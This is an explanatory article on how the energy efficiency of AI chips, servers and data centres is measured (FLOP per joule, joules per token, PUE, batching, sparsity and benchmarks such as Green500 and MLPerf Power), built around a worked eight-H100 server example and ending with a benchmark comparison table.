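# Energy efficiency of AI computation: how it is measured and whether prices reward it

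## What does "FLOPs per watt" mean, and what else is measured?

The energy efficiency of AI computation is the amount of useful computing work done per unit of electricity. For chips, engineers usually express it as "FLOPs per watt", the number of arithmetic operations per second divided by the power the chip draws. The Green500 list ranks supercomputers by the same ratio. Companies that run language models tend to count tokens instead, which are the pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that the models process. Data centre managers use power usage effectiveness (PUE), which compares a site's total energy with the energy that reaches its computers. Improving one of these ratios does not necessarily improve the others. It also does not automatically earn anyone money, because electricity, data centre space, chips and AI answers are each sold in different units.

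### Power, energy and operations

Power is the rate at which energy is used. One watt is one joule per second, so a chip that draws 700 watts for ten seconds uses 7,000 joules. Electricity bills measure energy in kilowatt-hours. One kilowatt-hour is the energy used by drawing 1,000 watts for an hour (3,600 seconds), or 3.6 million joules.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation: an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and for very large or very small values. FLOP/s is how many of them a machine does each second. Running a neural network consists mostly of such operations, since the network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers (its weights) and adds up the results. The spelling is a nuisance. "FLOPS", "FLOPs" and "flops" all occur, sometimes for the count and sometimes for the rate, and "FLOPs per watt" reads as though it were a count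 divided by a rate. What people mean by it is FLOP/s divided by watts, and then the seconds cancel:

$$\frac{\text{FLOP/s}}{\text{W}}=\frac{\text{FLOP}/\text{s}}{\text{J}/\text{s}}=\frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{J}}$$

A chip with one trillion FLOP/s per watt therefore does one trillion operations per joule. "Tokens per watt", industry shorthand for tokens per second per watt, likewise equals tokens per joule. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that throughput divided by power equals work divided by energy. An operator with a fixed supply of power wants the most tokens per second from each watt, while an operator worried about the electricity bill wants the fewest joules per token. These goals are equivalent because the two measures are reciprocals.

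### Training, inference and the two phases of an answer

Training sets a model's weights by running enormous amounts of text through the network and adjusting the weights slightly each time. Inference is using the finished model to answer requests. Inference took around three fifths of the machine-learning energy that Google reported in 2022, a figure cited in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026). That share has probably not shrunk since.

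Answering a request takes two phases. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the prompt's tokens in parallel, since they are all available from the start, and stores intermediate results for each one in a memory area called the KV cache. In the second, called decode, the chip produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Prefill draws high power for a short time, while decode draws lower power over many steps, as *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes.

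Decode draws less power because the arithmetic units are idle for much of it. *Understanding Efficiency* (2026) distinguishes compute-bound work, which is limited by the speed of arithmetic, from memory-bound work, which is limited by the movement of data. Prefill is mostly compute-bound, except for very short prompts. Decode for a few users at a time is memory-bound for models of any size. If a model has 70 billion weights of two bytes each and uses all of them for every token, the chips have to fetch 140 gigabytes from memory to produce one token. They do only one multiplication and one addition with each weight.

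### Batching

The remedy is batching, which means producing tokens for many users in the same step so that one fetch of the weights can serve them all. Current serving software uses continuous batching, which adds a new request as soon as an old one finishes.

Batching also reduces each token's share of the power that a chip draws regardless of what it is doing. Chung and colleagues call this static power, as opposed to dynamic power, which rises with activity. A chip with only 60% of its computing units busy still draws all of its static power for as long as the job lasts. Because batching produces more tokens per second, that power is spread over more tokens.

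Yang and Armour measured the effect on a server with eight NVIDIA H100s, which are data centre GPUs (graphics processing units). They compared seven model configurations running one request at a time with runs in which a constant backlog kept the server full. With one request at a time, throughput was lower by a factor of 11, but power was lower by a factor of only 1.5. Each token took 6.6 times as much energy on average, ranging from 2.9 to 18.5 times.

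Other measurements give very different multiples. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that going from one request to 64 on a single H100 cut the energy per token by a factor of 43 to 47. The maximum possible factor was 64, which would require a step for 64 users to take no more time or power than a step for one. Chung and colleagues put the gain from larger batches at three to five times. Part of the difference comes from the starting batch size, since going from one request to two saves far more energy per token than going from 100 to 101. The type of model probably matters too. Six of the seven configurations in the eight-GPU test were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for any one token, so two users in the same batch often need different weights and share less of the fetching. No single multiple describes the gain from batching, but in all three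 sources it is several times on unchanged hardware.

Batching has limits. A larger batch makes each user wait longer between tokens, and every request needs its own KV cache, which grows with the length of the text. Chung and colleagues ran Qwen 3 32B on a B200, a chip from the NVIDIA generation after the H100. The chip could hold 512 ordinary conversations at once but only 128 reasoning problems, because the model's written reasoning ran to about 7,000 tokens, compared with about 600 for a chat reply.

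### Chip, output and facility

*A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (Qi He, 2025) attributes the confusion over efficiency figures to facility engineering, chip design and economics having developed separately, each with its own metrics. Its important point is that no formula converts a PUE into FLOPs per watt. Energy metrics alone fall into three levels that need to be distinguished.

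For a chip, the ratio is FLOP per joule. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, and at up to 700 watts. That rate depends on sparsity, a feature that NVIDIA says doubles the standard rate for networks whose weights contain zeros in a regular pattern. The rate without sparsity, called the dense rate, is about 989 trillion. Dividing this by 700 watts gives 1.41 trillion FLOP per joule. This is a maximum, and the share of it that goes into useful model computation is the chip's utilisation.

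Energy use can also be measured against a model's output, either in joules per token (watts divided by tokens per second) or in joules per answer (joules per token multiplied by the number of tokens). The difference between two tasks can be much larger per answer than per token. On the B200, Qwen 3 32B used 0.151 joules per token in conversation and 0.312 on reasoning problems, about twice as much. Per answer, it used 95 joules in conversation and 2,192 on reasoning problems, 23 times as much, because the reasoning answers were also eleven times as long.

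Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. A perfect PUE is 1.0. At a PUE of 1.25, for every joule that goes into a server, the facility uses another quarter of a joule for cooling, power conversion, lighting and other overhead.

Every energy figure also has a measurement boundary, meaning the equipment it includes. Yang and Armour count only the accelerator chips. A meter on the whole server would add the ordinary processors, main memory, fans and network cards. According to *TokenPowerBench* (2025), GPUs typically account for over 60% of the server's total. A meter at the edge of the site would also add the PUE overhead.

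### How a gain at one level disappears at another

The 70-billion-weight model shows how far apart the levels can be. Two operations per weight make about 140 billion FLOP per token. An H100 at its dense peak would need 0.1 joules for that. Yang and Armour measured 33 joules per token when serving a model of that size to one user at a time on eight H100s. Doubling the chip's peak FLOP per joule would do little to narrow that gap, because arithmetic was not the server's bottleneck.

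Lower precision is a cleaner test, since it changes the chip-level figure without changing the hardware. FP8, a format with 8 bits per number, doubles the H100's listed peak compared with BF16. Chung and colleagues found that at batch sizes of 8 to 16, FP8 used more energy per token in all seven of their comparisons, with a median of 30% more, because converting between formats added work and the small batches left the faster circuits partly idle. At batch sizes of 65 to 256, it used less in 11 of 12 cases, by a median of 11%. On fully loaded servers, Yang and Armour measured 27% less energy over 28 pairs of models with almost no change in test scores, which is still well short of the halving implied by the specification sheet.

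New chips can save less energy than expected for the same reason. At matched limits on response time, Chung and colleagues found that the B200 used less energy per token than the H100 in 63 of 72 language-model comparisons, with a median saving of 35%, but the H100 used less in the other nine. In tests where users sent video, the server's ordinary processors prepared the images too slowly to give the GPU enough work. Replacing only the GPU with a faster one would have made that shortage worse.

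Sometimes an apparent energy saving exists only because the measurement leaves out part of the hardware. The GB10, a chip for small desktop machines, used 0.61 times the energy of a workstation graphics card when Yang and Armour counted only the GB10's GPU circuits. But the card's reading included its memory, and the GB10's did not. When they counted the GB10's whole package, the ratio became 1.03.

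Energy saved per token can also be used to produce more tokens. Across 44 models with an optional "thinking" mode, switching it on multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average. Scores rose by a median of 4.5 points, but eight models scored lower. Whether that counts as lower efficiency depends on how much the user values the extra points, which joules per token doesn't measure.

The facility level has less room for improvement than the other two. Cutting PUE from 1.25 to 1.10 saves 12% of a site's electricity if the computers use the same amount as before. That is small compared with the 6.6-fold difference in efficiency between a full server and one handling requests one at a time. PUE does not measure that waste, and it can even rise when servers become more efficient, because cooling and other overheads rarely fall proportionally.

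### What buyers pay for

There are four main kinds of payment between the power station and the person using an AI model. An electricity tariff sets what a data centre pays its supplier, in dollars per kilowatt-hour and often also per kilowatt of peak or reserved demand. Under a colocation contract, a company rents space, power and cooling for its own servers in someone else's data centre, typically at a price per kilowatt reserved. Cloud customers rent GPUs by the GPU-hour, which is one graphics processor for one hour. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual H100 deals stood at $2.74 while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Under per-token pricing, the user of a model pays for the amount of text going in and out. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* tracks these prices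 daily in dollars per million tokens.

None of the four is measured in computation per joule. A kilowatt-hour measures electricity but not the work done with it, a reserved kilowatt measures capacity, and a GPU-hour measures time. A token measures work, but its price doesn't show how much electricity that work used.

### The worked server

Every calculation from here on uses the same hypothetical server, with the same assumed figures.

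| Quantity | Assumed value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Eight H100 GPUs in one server | Layout of the DGX H100, a server from NVIDIA |
| Power, whole server | 10.2 kW | Maximum in the specification from NVIDIA |
| PUE | 1.25 | Round figure |
| Peak rate per GPU | 989 trillion dense BF16 FLOP/s | Half the listed rate with sparsity |
| Utilisation | 40% | Round figure |
| Rental price | $2.65 per GPU-hour | Slightly below the October index in EconoTimes |
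| Electricity price | $0.08 per kWh | Round figure |

The eight GPUs have a combined peak of 7.9 quadrillion FLOP/s, and 40% of that is 3.2 quadrillion. Dividing by the server's 10,200 watts gives 0.31 trillion useful FLOP per joule. With a PUE of 1.25, the site draws 12.75 kW to run the server, which lowers the figure to 0.25 trillion, less than a fifth of the 1.41 trillion from the chip's specification.

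The power figure is rather high. NVIDIA's *HGX H100 PCF Summary* gives 5.6 kW as the typical draw of the board that holds the eight GPUs, so the rest of the server would have to draw another 4.6 kW to reach the maximum, and few servers run at their maximum all day. The assumption therefore overstates the electricity bill and makes saving power look somewhat more worthwhile than it is for a real server of this type.

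## How much computation does a chip deliver per joule during real work?

Kirk Cameron and Wu-chun Feng, computer scientists at Virginia Tech, created the Green500 in 2006 and presented the first list a year later. Several laboratories had missed the deadline to submit power measurements, so the first list used estimates based on their equipment's electrical ratings. The estimates caused some controversy, and a revised list followed in February 2008. The Green500 has since merged with TOP500, the ranking of supercomputers by speed, which comes out every June and November.

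### The Green500 test

Each machine runs LINPACK, a program that solves a large system of linear equations. Solving *n* equations takes about 2*n*³/3 operations. The machine's score is that count divided by the running time and the measured power. LINPACK uses FP64 (double precision), a 64-bit format that holds about 16 significant decimal digits.

KAIROS, a fairly small machine at the University of Toulouse, leads the November 2026 list with 73.3 billion FLOP per joule. It uses NVIDIA's GH200, which joins an ordinary processor to a GPU of the H100's generation. The machines in second and third place have the same design. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) explains that efficiency tends to fall slightly as a system grows. This is consistent with the result for second-placed ROMEO-2025, which is about three times as fast as KAIROS and reaches 70.9 billion. But in the June table from TOP500 (2026),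 the third machine, an extension to the Levante computer in Germany, is smaller than ROMEO-2025 and reaches only 69.4 billion. Differences of a few percent on this list therefore depend on more than the chip and the size of the machine.

The list is a poor guide to AI mainly because it ranks machines in double precision (FP64). Weather and physics simulations need many digits because rounding errors can build up over millions of steps, but neural networks work with much coarser numbers. A variant of the benchmark called HPL-MxP does most of its arithmetic at low precision and then refines the answer. IT-Online reported that in the June 2026 results, El Capitan, an American government supercomputer, ran 9.2 times as fast on this variant as in double precision, while the factor for SoftBank's CHIE-4 was 24.4. Two machines can therefore swap places when ranked at the precision AI uses instead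 of FP64.

The newest AI hardware is also largely missing. Every machine in the Green500's top ten uses either a GPU of the H100's generation or AMD's MI300A, which went on sale in 2023. Only 27 systems were new to the TOP500 in November 2026, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026). *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links the shortage of new entries to AI data centres taking up the new hardware.

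### Number formats

A chip can do more operations per joule when the numbers are shorter. The circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their number of digits, and shorter numbers also take less energy to store and move. NVIDIA's data sheet for the H100 shows this effect. The last two columns below follow from the sheet's listed rates, 700-watt limit and footnote on sparsity.

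| Format | Bits per number | Listed rate, trillion FLOP/s | Rate without sparsity, trillion FLOP/s | Trillion FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 64 | 67 | 67 | 0.10 |
| TF32 | 19 | 989 | 495 | 0.71 |
| BF16 | 16 | 1,979 | 989 | 1.41 |
| FP8 | 8 | 3,958 | 1,979 | 2.83 |

All of these rates are for the chip's tensor cores, circuits built for multiplying matrices. At the same power, the chip's FLOPs per watt are 30 times higher in FP8 than in FP64, so the figure is close to meaningless without a number format.

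An 8-bit number has little room for both precision and range, and NVIDIA describes two FP8 layouts for the H100. One has four bits for the exponent and three for the digits, which gives finer steps over a narrower range, while the other has five and two. The chip adds up the products in a 16-bit or 32-bit format to slow the buildup of rounding errors. Its software switches between FP8 and 16-bit arithmetic from one layer of the network to the next. Blackwell, the next generation, added a four-bit format called NVFP4. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values. A chip that supports FP4 can have a much higher headline rate than its predecessor without being any better at work that still needs 8 or 16 bits.

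### The sparsity trap

The H100's listed rate of 1,979 trillion BF16 FLOP/s applies only when two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The chip skips the multiplications by zero, but the listed rate counts them as if it had done them. NVIDIA's 2022 announcement of the chip called these rates "effective" and gave the ordinary ones beside them. Its later data sheet gives only the higher rates, with an asterisk that points to a footnote. Most large language models don't have zeros in this pattern, so the ordinary rate, which is half as high, is the relevant one for them.

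The same numbers also appear in different rows. The BF16 rate with sparsity equals the FP8 rate without it, and 989 trillion is both the TF32 rate with sparsity and the BF16 rate without it. If someone copies a number without its asterisk, the mistake is hard to spot later.

*Position* (2026), for example, argues that researchers should judge inference by the tokens it produces from a given supply of energy, but it lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s as the H100's plain BF16 peak. Dividing that by 700 watts would give 2.8 trillion FLOP per joule, twice the dense figure. The paper offers its table only as order-of-magnitude values, for which a factor of two may be tolerable. But it also proposes a test of whether a data centre is short of chips or short of power, which compares the site's watts per FLOP/s with the joules per FLOP that its work requires. Using the doubled peak in that test would make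 power look scarcer than it is. The paper recommends using the throughput a system actually achieves, which avoids the problem.

### Rated and measured power

The energy figure in the ratio can also mislead if it is based on rated power, the maximum that a manufacturer specifies for a server. According to Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, rated power is generally the sum of the maximum ratings of all the components. Those components rarely all reach their maximum at once.

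Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, metered an eight-GPU H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory. It was rated at 10.2 kW, the same as the server in the worked example. It drew 1.86 kW while idle, and its median draw was 7.92 kW while training a language model with 13 billion weights. When they stress-tested the GPUs and the ordinary processors together to find the server's maximum draw, it peaked at 8.48 kW.

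One server is a small sample, and large training runs use thousands. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds measurements from a cloud company's training runs, some of them on many servers. Even the intensive jobs averaged no more than 76% of rated power. Estimates based on the rating were off by 27–37%, while a model based on the number of operations each server performed was off by about 11%. There is thus good evidence that rated power overstates the energy of training on H100s by roughly a quarter to a third. These measurements don't show whether the same is true of newer servers.

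But a server that draws more power can use less energy for the same work if it finishes sooner. Latif and colleagues also trained an image classifier twice, each time with 200 passes through the same pictures. With batches of 512 pictures, the server drew a median of 4.68 kW and took almost 27 hours, using 123 kWh. With batches of 4,096, it drew 6.26 kW but finished in about five hours, using 30 kWh. The comparison holds the number of passes fixed, but not the accuracy of the finished classifier, so it may somewhat overstate the benefit of larger batches.

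### Data movement and utilisation

The H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory. To avoid being memory-bound at 989 trillion FLOP/s, it has to do about 295 operations with each byte:

$$\frac{989\times10^{12}\ \text{FLOP/s}}{3.35\times10^{12}\ \text{bytes/s}}\approx 295\ \text{FLOP per byte}$$

With two bytes per BF16 weight and two operations per weight for each token, the chip must process about 295 tokens each time it reads the weights before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. FP8 doesn't lower this threshold, because it halves the bytes per weight but doubles the operations the chip can do in the same time. Training processes thousands of tokens together, well above the threshold. Producing answers for a few users falls below it, so the figures for that work need separate treatment.

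Moving data also uses energy, even when it causes no delay. Public figures for this are scarce. NVIDIA says that delivering the numbers to be multiplied takes up to 30% less power in the H100's tensor cores than in its predecessor's, but it doesn't give the energy in joules.

Training still falls well short of the peak. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers split it among several GPUs, for example by dividing each layer's matrices or giving each GPU different layers. The GPUs then have to exchange intermediate results and sometimes wait for one another. Some steps between the matrix multiplications also run on slower circuits. These factors reduce efficiency less on LINPACK, the benchmark used for the Green500. Otus, a German machine with H100s, reaches 68 billion FLOP per joule on that list, which is 71% of what the chip's FP64 peak and rated power would give, even though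 the measurement includes the rest of the machine. The server in the worked example reaches 22% of the equivalent BF16 figure.

Its 40% utilisation is an assumption. Three other sources give utilisation figures, but these can't simply replace it because they use the word in different senses, and none is a share of peak FLOP/s. Latif and colleagues report 93% for the GPUs in their language-model training, but the monitoring software behind such figures typically records the share of time in which a GPU is doing anything at all. A GPU can be busy 93% of the time and still do less than half the arithmetic it is capable of. Smith and colleagues assume 80% for training servers, averaged over a year in which active training counts as roughly 100% and idle periods as zero. *Position* gives a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for inference, to account for losses such as queueing that come after the slowdown from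 memory.

Idle periods matter too, since a server does no useful work with the power it draws while waiting. Smith and colleagues calculate average power as

$$P_{\text{average}}=U\,P_{\text{working}}+(1-U)\,P_{\text{idle}}$$

where *U* is utilisation in their sense. For inference servers they assume that it will reach only 20% by 2030, because operators install enough machines for the busiest hours. With the Brookhaven server's 7.92 kW at work and 1.86 kW at idle, the average comes to 3.07 kW. Five hours at that rate take 15.4 kWh and yield one hour's worth of full-speed work, which would otherwise take 7.92 kWh. Idling has nearly doubled the energy per operation. It could be worse in practice. Some industry experts told Smith and colleagues that idle power might be as much as half of rated power where operators keep servers alert for quick replies, although a hardware architect at a chip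 maker supported a figure of 20%. At half of rated power, the same hour of work would take about 28 kWh.

### A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which makes that a convenient size for an example. At 40% utilisation, each H100 contributes 396 trillion useful FLOP/s:

$$\frac{10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}}{0.40\times 989\times10^{12}\ \text{FLOP/s}}=2.53\times10^{10}\ \text{GPU-seconds}\approx 7.0\ \text{million GPU-hours}$$

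The run would take ten thousand GPUs 29 days, or about 878,000 server-hours with eight GPUs per server. At 10.2 kW each, the servers use 8.95 GWh (one gigawatt-hour is a million kilowatt-hours), and a PUE of 1.25 raises the total to 11.2 GWh. Roughly a thousand American homes use that much electricity in a year, and it costs about $0.9 million at the assumed price.

The chip's peak efficiency would have suggested a much smaller number:

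| What the calculation includes | Trillion FLOP per joule | Energy for the run |
|---|---|---|
| GPU at dense BF16 peak, 700 W | 1.41 | 2.0 GWh |
| The same at 40% utilisation | 0.57 | 4.9 GWh |
| Whole server, 10.2 kW | 0.31 | 9.0 GWh |
| Whole facility, PUE 1.25 | 0.25 | 11.2 GWh |

Utilisation has the largest effect, multiplying the energy estimate by 2.5. The rest of the server multiplies it by 1.8 and the building by 1.25. Mistakenly applying the same 40% utilisation to the sparse peak would halve the result to 5.6 GWh.

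Two of the assumptions are off in opposite directions. The rated 10.2 kW is too high. At the 7.92 kW that Latif and colleagues measured, the run takes 8.7 GWh. But the calculation leaves out the switches that connect the servers and the machines that manage them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that this equipment adds 14% to the servers' power, based on NVIDIA's reference design for a newer system. With both corrections, the run takes 9.9 GWh.

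Epoch AI's own conversion from GPU power to site power has slightly more steps than the one for the worked server. It multiplies 1.53 for the rest of the server by 1.14 for the other computing equipment and 1.4 for the building at peak load, so the site draws 2.44 watts for every watt a GPU uses. The GPUs then take about 40% of the power, compared with 44% in the worked example. The multiplier for the building is the least certain. Smith and colleagues estimate an average PUE of only 1.145 for American facilities with AI equipment. Their figure is a yearly average and Epoch AI's is for peak operation, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. With both corrections and a PUE of 1.145, the run would take 9.1 GWh.

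Utilisation could change the answer more than any of this. If power stayed the same, the original 11.2 GWh would become 14.9 GWh at 30% utilisation and 9.0 GWh at 50%. The true range is a little narrower, because a chip that does less arithmetic draws somewhat less power.

### How fast chips have improved

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading AI chips had doubled about every two years. The most efficient chips at the time in 16-bit arithmetic were Meta's in-house MTIA, at up to 2.1 trillion FLOP per joule, and the H100, at 1.4 trillion. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, an overview with entries up to September 2026, still gives an improvement of roughly 40% a year. The power needed to train the largest models was doubling annually as of 2025, so efficiency gains have slowed the growth in electricity use but have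 not come close to stopping it.

The trend is in rated peak efficiency, because it relies on data sheets, as Epoch AI explains in the notes to its hardware database. Actual efficiency could have risen faster or slower, depending on how utilisation changed. The Green500 offers a rough check, since its figures come from measurements of whole machines. The leader in November 2012 reached 2.5 billion FLOP per joule, and the current leader, KAIROS, reaches 73.3 billion, an improvement of about 27% a year. The slower pace isn't surprising, because chip makers have put much of their effort into low precision. KAIROS has held the record for a year.

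Comparing successive NVIDIA chips requires the same number format and the same measurement boundary. In dense BF16 and at the chip's rated power, the A100 of 2020 performs 312 trillion FLOP/s at 400 watts, or 0.78 trillion FLOP per joule. The H100 of 2022 performs 1.41 trillion FLOP per joule. The B200, announced in 2024, performs about 2,250 trillion FLOP/s at 1,000 watts, or 2.25 trillion FLOP per joule. Efficiency therefore rose by about 80% from the A100 to the H100 and 60% from the H100 to the B200, or about 30% a year overall. Chung and colleagues measured a median energy saving of 35% when they replaced an H100 with a B200, which is equivalent to 1.5 times as much output per joule. That is close to the 1.6 times on the data sheets, but the agreement is partly luck, because much of the work they measured depended more on memory than on arithmetic.

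### What the vendor's multiples compare

NVIDIA announced that the H100 had about six times the peak throughput of the A100. The company attributes the increase to 22% more processing blocks, a doubling of each block's speed at a given clock rate, a clock about 1.3 times as fast, and another doubling from FP8. The A100 doesn't support FP8, so the figure compares 8-bit arithmetic on the H100 with 16-bit arithmetic on the A100. When both chips use BF16, the H100 has 3.2 times the peak throughput. It also draws 75% more power, so it performs 1.8 times as many operations per joule.

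More recent claims are much larger. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* claims that the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, delivers up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt of the H100's generation when running the language model DeepSeek-R1. It claims up to another tenfold gain for Vera Rubin, the platform after Blackwell, on the model Kimi K2. Both figures are for inference, measured in tokens per second per megawatt. The 50-fold gain comes from improved software and faster connections between GPUs as well as the new chips, and it applies at the most favourable operating point.

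Such a gain can be real for a customer who runs that model at that speed. But it doesn't measure improvement in FLOP per joule, and multiplying 50 by ten would combine results for two different models. The same page claims a million-fold improvement in inference throughput per megawatt over six generations of NVIDIA chips. At Epoch AI's rate of 40% a year, an improvement of that size would take 41 years.

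## How is the energy of an AI answer measured?

The energy of an AI answer depends on the chip's FLOP per joule, the model and how busy the server is. Researchers therefore measure the energy a server uses while it answers a known set of prompts, then divide it by the output. They can count the output in tokens, whole answers or correct answers, and that choice affects which model looks efficient.

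### Tokens, queries and correct answers

Researchers usually calculate joules per token by dividing the energy used by the number of output tokens alone. That energy includes processing the prompt, so a long prompt with a short answer gives a high figure. The measure works well for comparing two ways of running the same model, but it is less reliable for comparing different models, because some produce longer answers than others. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, found that Mistral Large's answers were on average 36% longer than those of Mixtral 8x7B.

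Joules per query avoids this problem because it covers the whole answer, but energy use varies enormously between queries. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates from 13 sources and adjusted them to cover the whole server plus the facility's overhead. The typical values were 0.34 watt-hours (about 1,200 joules) for a short chat answer, 4.7 watt-hours (about 17,000 joules) for an answer with reasoning and 150 watt-hours (about 540,000 joules) for a task given to a coding agent. The reasoning value is the least reliable, because nine of its ten estimates come from a single modelling study.

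Neither measure takes account of whether the answer is right. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, a benchmark of commercial AI services, use joules per correct answer:

$$J_{\text{correct}}=\frac{j\times T}{A}$$

Here *j* is joules per output token, *T* is the number of tokens the model needs for a problem, and *A* is its accuracy, between 0 and 1. A model that uses 0.5 joules per token and 1,000 tokens per problem, and solves 80% of problems correctly, uses 625 joules per correct answer. This figure falls when the model uses less energy per token, gives shorter answers or is more accurate, and it is infinite for a model that never answers correctly.

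The formula also favors some bad trade-offs. If a developer halves a model's energy use and its accuracy drops from 80% to 41%, the energy per correct answer still falls slightly. That trade-off is reasonable for a user who can spot a wrong answer without effort and try again, but not for one who acts on it. If a model is already more than 50% accurate, no gain in accuracy can offset a doubling of energy in this score. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) adds a minimum quality requirement to its score so that low-energy, low-quality models don't score well. Yang and Armour keep quality and energy as two separate numbers for the same reason.

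### Accuracy per watt and accuracy per joule

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, studied whether small models on personal machines could take over work from data centres. They define two main measures:

$$\text{accuracy per watt}=\frac{\text{average accuracy}}{\text{average power}}\qquad\text{accuracy per joule}=\frac{\text{average accuracy}}{\text{average energy per query}}$$

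Accuracy per watt isn't equivalent to accuracy per joule, because accuracy isn't a rate and dividing it by watts ignores how long an answer takes. FLOP/s per watt is equivalent to FLOP per joule because FLOP/s already accounts for time.

Suppose two machines both get 70% of answers right, but one draws 100 watts for 20 seconds per answer and the other draws 400 watts for two seconds. The slower machine has four times the accuracy per watt, but it uses 2,000 joules per answer while the faster one uses 800. A machine can therefore score better on accuracy per watt while using more energy. The measure can still make sense for a laptop with limited power or cooling. A data centre short of power needs as many correct answers per second as possible from each watt, which accuracy per joule measures. Accuracy per joule is the reciprocal of joules per correct answer, so it rewards the same bad trades.

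Between 2023 and 2025, accuracy per watt improved 5.3-fold, while accuracy per joule improved 18-fold. Better models contributed a 3.1-fold gain to both measures. Better hardware contributed a 1.7-fold gain in accuracy per watt and a 5.9-fold gain in accuracy per joule, because newer chips mainly finished sooner and only the per-joule measure takes time into account.

The study's accuracy figures also need careful reading, because about half of its more than one million prompts were ordinary chat, which often has no single right answer. For the chat prompts, a language model compared each reply with one from a much larger model, and a tie counted as correct. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also ran one query at a time, which is realistic for a laptop but not for a data centre. They found that cloud chips had at least 1.4 times the accuracy per watt of local ones running the same models. If many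 users shared each cloud chip, the gap in energy per answer would probably be much wider.

### Taking a measurement

A measurement starts with the workload, meaning a fixed set of prompts and usually a maximum length for the answers. Length affects the average energy per token because late tokens take more energy than early ones. In Yang and Armour's longest runs, energy per token rose by a factor of 2.0 to 4.9 between about the first 8,000 tokens of an answer and the last. Energy per token also depends on the type of input. Chung and colleagues found that prompts with images took 1.1 to 5.2 times as much energy per token as plain text, and prompts with video took 1.3 to 15 times as much.

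The tester then sets targets for quality and speed. Otherwise, the easiest ways to save energy would be to use a worse model or to make everyone wait while the server builds up huge batches. The right speed target depends on the task. People read a chat answer as it appears, so the tokens only have to keep up with the reader, but a programmer usually needs the whole piece of code before any of it is useful. The speed target can also change which hardware uses less energy. Chung and colleagues found that one Qwen model used less energy on two H100s than on a single, newer B200 when the limit was 50 milliseconds between tokens, although the B200 usually used less when the limit was looser.

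Next, the tester loads the server and waits for it to reach a steady state. Batches are small at the beginning and end of a run, which raises the energy per token, so the ML.ENERGY benchmark uses only the period when the batch is at its configured maximum size. Yang and Armour sent 1.5 times as many simultaneous requests as the server would admit, then discarded the first 10% and last 15% of each run.

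There are two common ways to sample the power. A GPU has sensors that software can read, which is convenient and works on rented machines. Saad-Falcon and colleagues read them every 50 milliseconds, because a reading every 15 seconds would miss most of what happens during a short answer. They note that software readings can be off by 10–15%. The alternative is an external meter between the server and the wall socket. Either way, multiplying each reading by the time until the next one and adding up the results gives the energy:

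$$E\approx\sum_i P_i\,\Delta t_i$$

If the example server draws 10.2 kW for a minute, it uses 612,000 joules. At an assumed 5,000 tokens per second, a rate that depends heavily on the model, it produces 300,000 tokens in that minute, using 2.04 joules for each.

Nobody can meter a single answer directly on a busy server, because the server is working on hundreds of others at the same moment. Chung, Liu and colleagues calculate an average instead:

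$$E_{\text{answer}}=\frac{E_{\text{steady}}}{N_{\text{steady}}}\times\bar{n}$$

The fraction is the energy per token during the settled period, and *n̄* is the average number of tokens in an answer. A 500-token answer from the server in the worked example takes 1,020 joules. Since the formula gives every token the same energy, it can't show how much more energy an unusually long answer takes.

The last step is to state the measurement boundary, which makes a large difference here:

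| Equipment included | Power | Joules per token | Joules per 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight GPUs at 700 W | 5.6 kW | 1.12 | 560 |
| Whole server | 10.2 kW | 2.04 | 1,020 |
| Whole facility, PUE 1.25 | 12.75 kW | 2.55 | 1,275 |

For the worked server, the facility figure is 2.3 times the GPU figure. Bahi multiplies accelerator-only estimates by 1.72, a ratio taken from Google's measurement of its own text prompts. The worked server's factor is higher partly because it uses the server's rated maximum power and a worse PUE than Google's. Bahi's factor doesn't quite fit its purpose, because Google's total includes idle machines, which Bahi's boundary is meant to exclude, but the factor affects only three of the 134 estimates.

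Estimates based on a chip's rated power can be even further off than those based on a server's. Chung, Liu and colleagues found that estimates from the chip's rating were too high by a factor of 4.1 in the worst case, which was a small model running on an H100.

### MLPerf Power, ML.ENERGY and AI Energy Score

Three public benchmarks make these choices differently.

| | MLPerf Power | ML.ENERGY | AI Energy Score |
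|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the test | Companies and universities, on their own systems | A University of Michigan team | A project led by a Hugging Face researcher |
| Equipment metered | Whole system, without external cooling | GPUs only | GPUs only |
| Load | Depends on the test scenario | Full server, at several batch sizes | One query at a time |
| Quality | Minimum accuracy | No minimum | Not part of the rating |
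| Speed | Limits in some scenarios | Limit chosen by the user | Not part of the rating |
| Main result | Samples per joule | Joules per answer | One to five stars |

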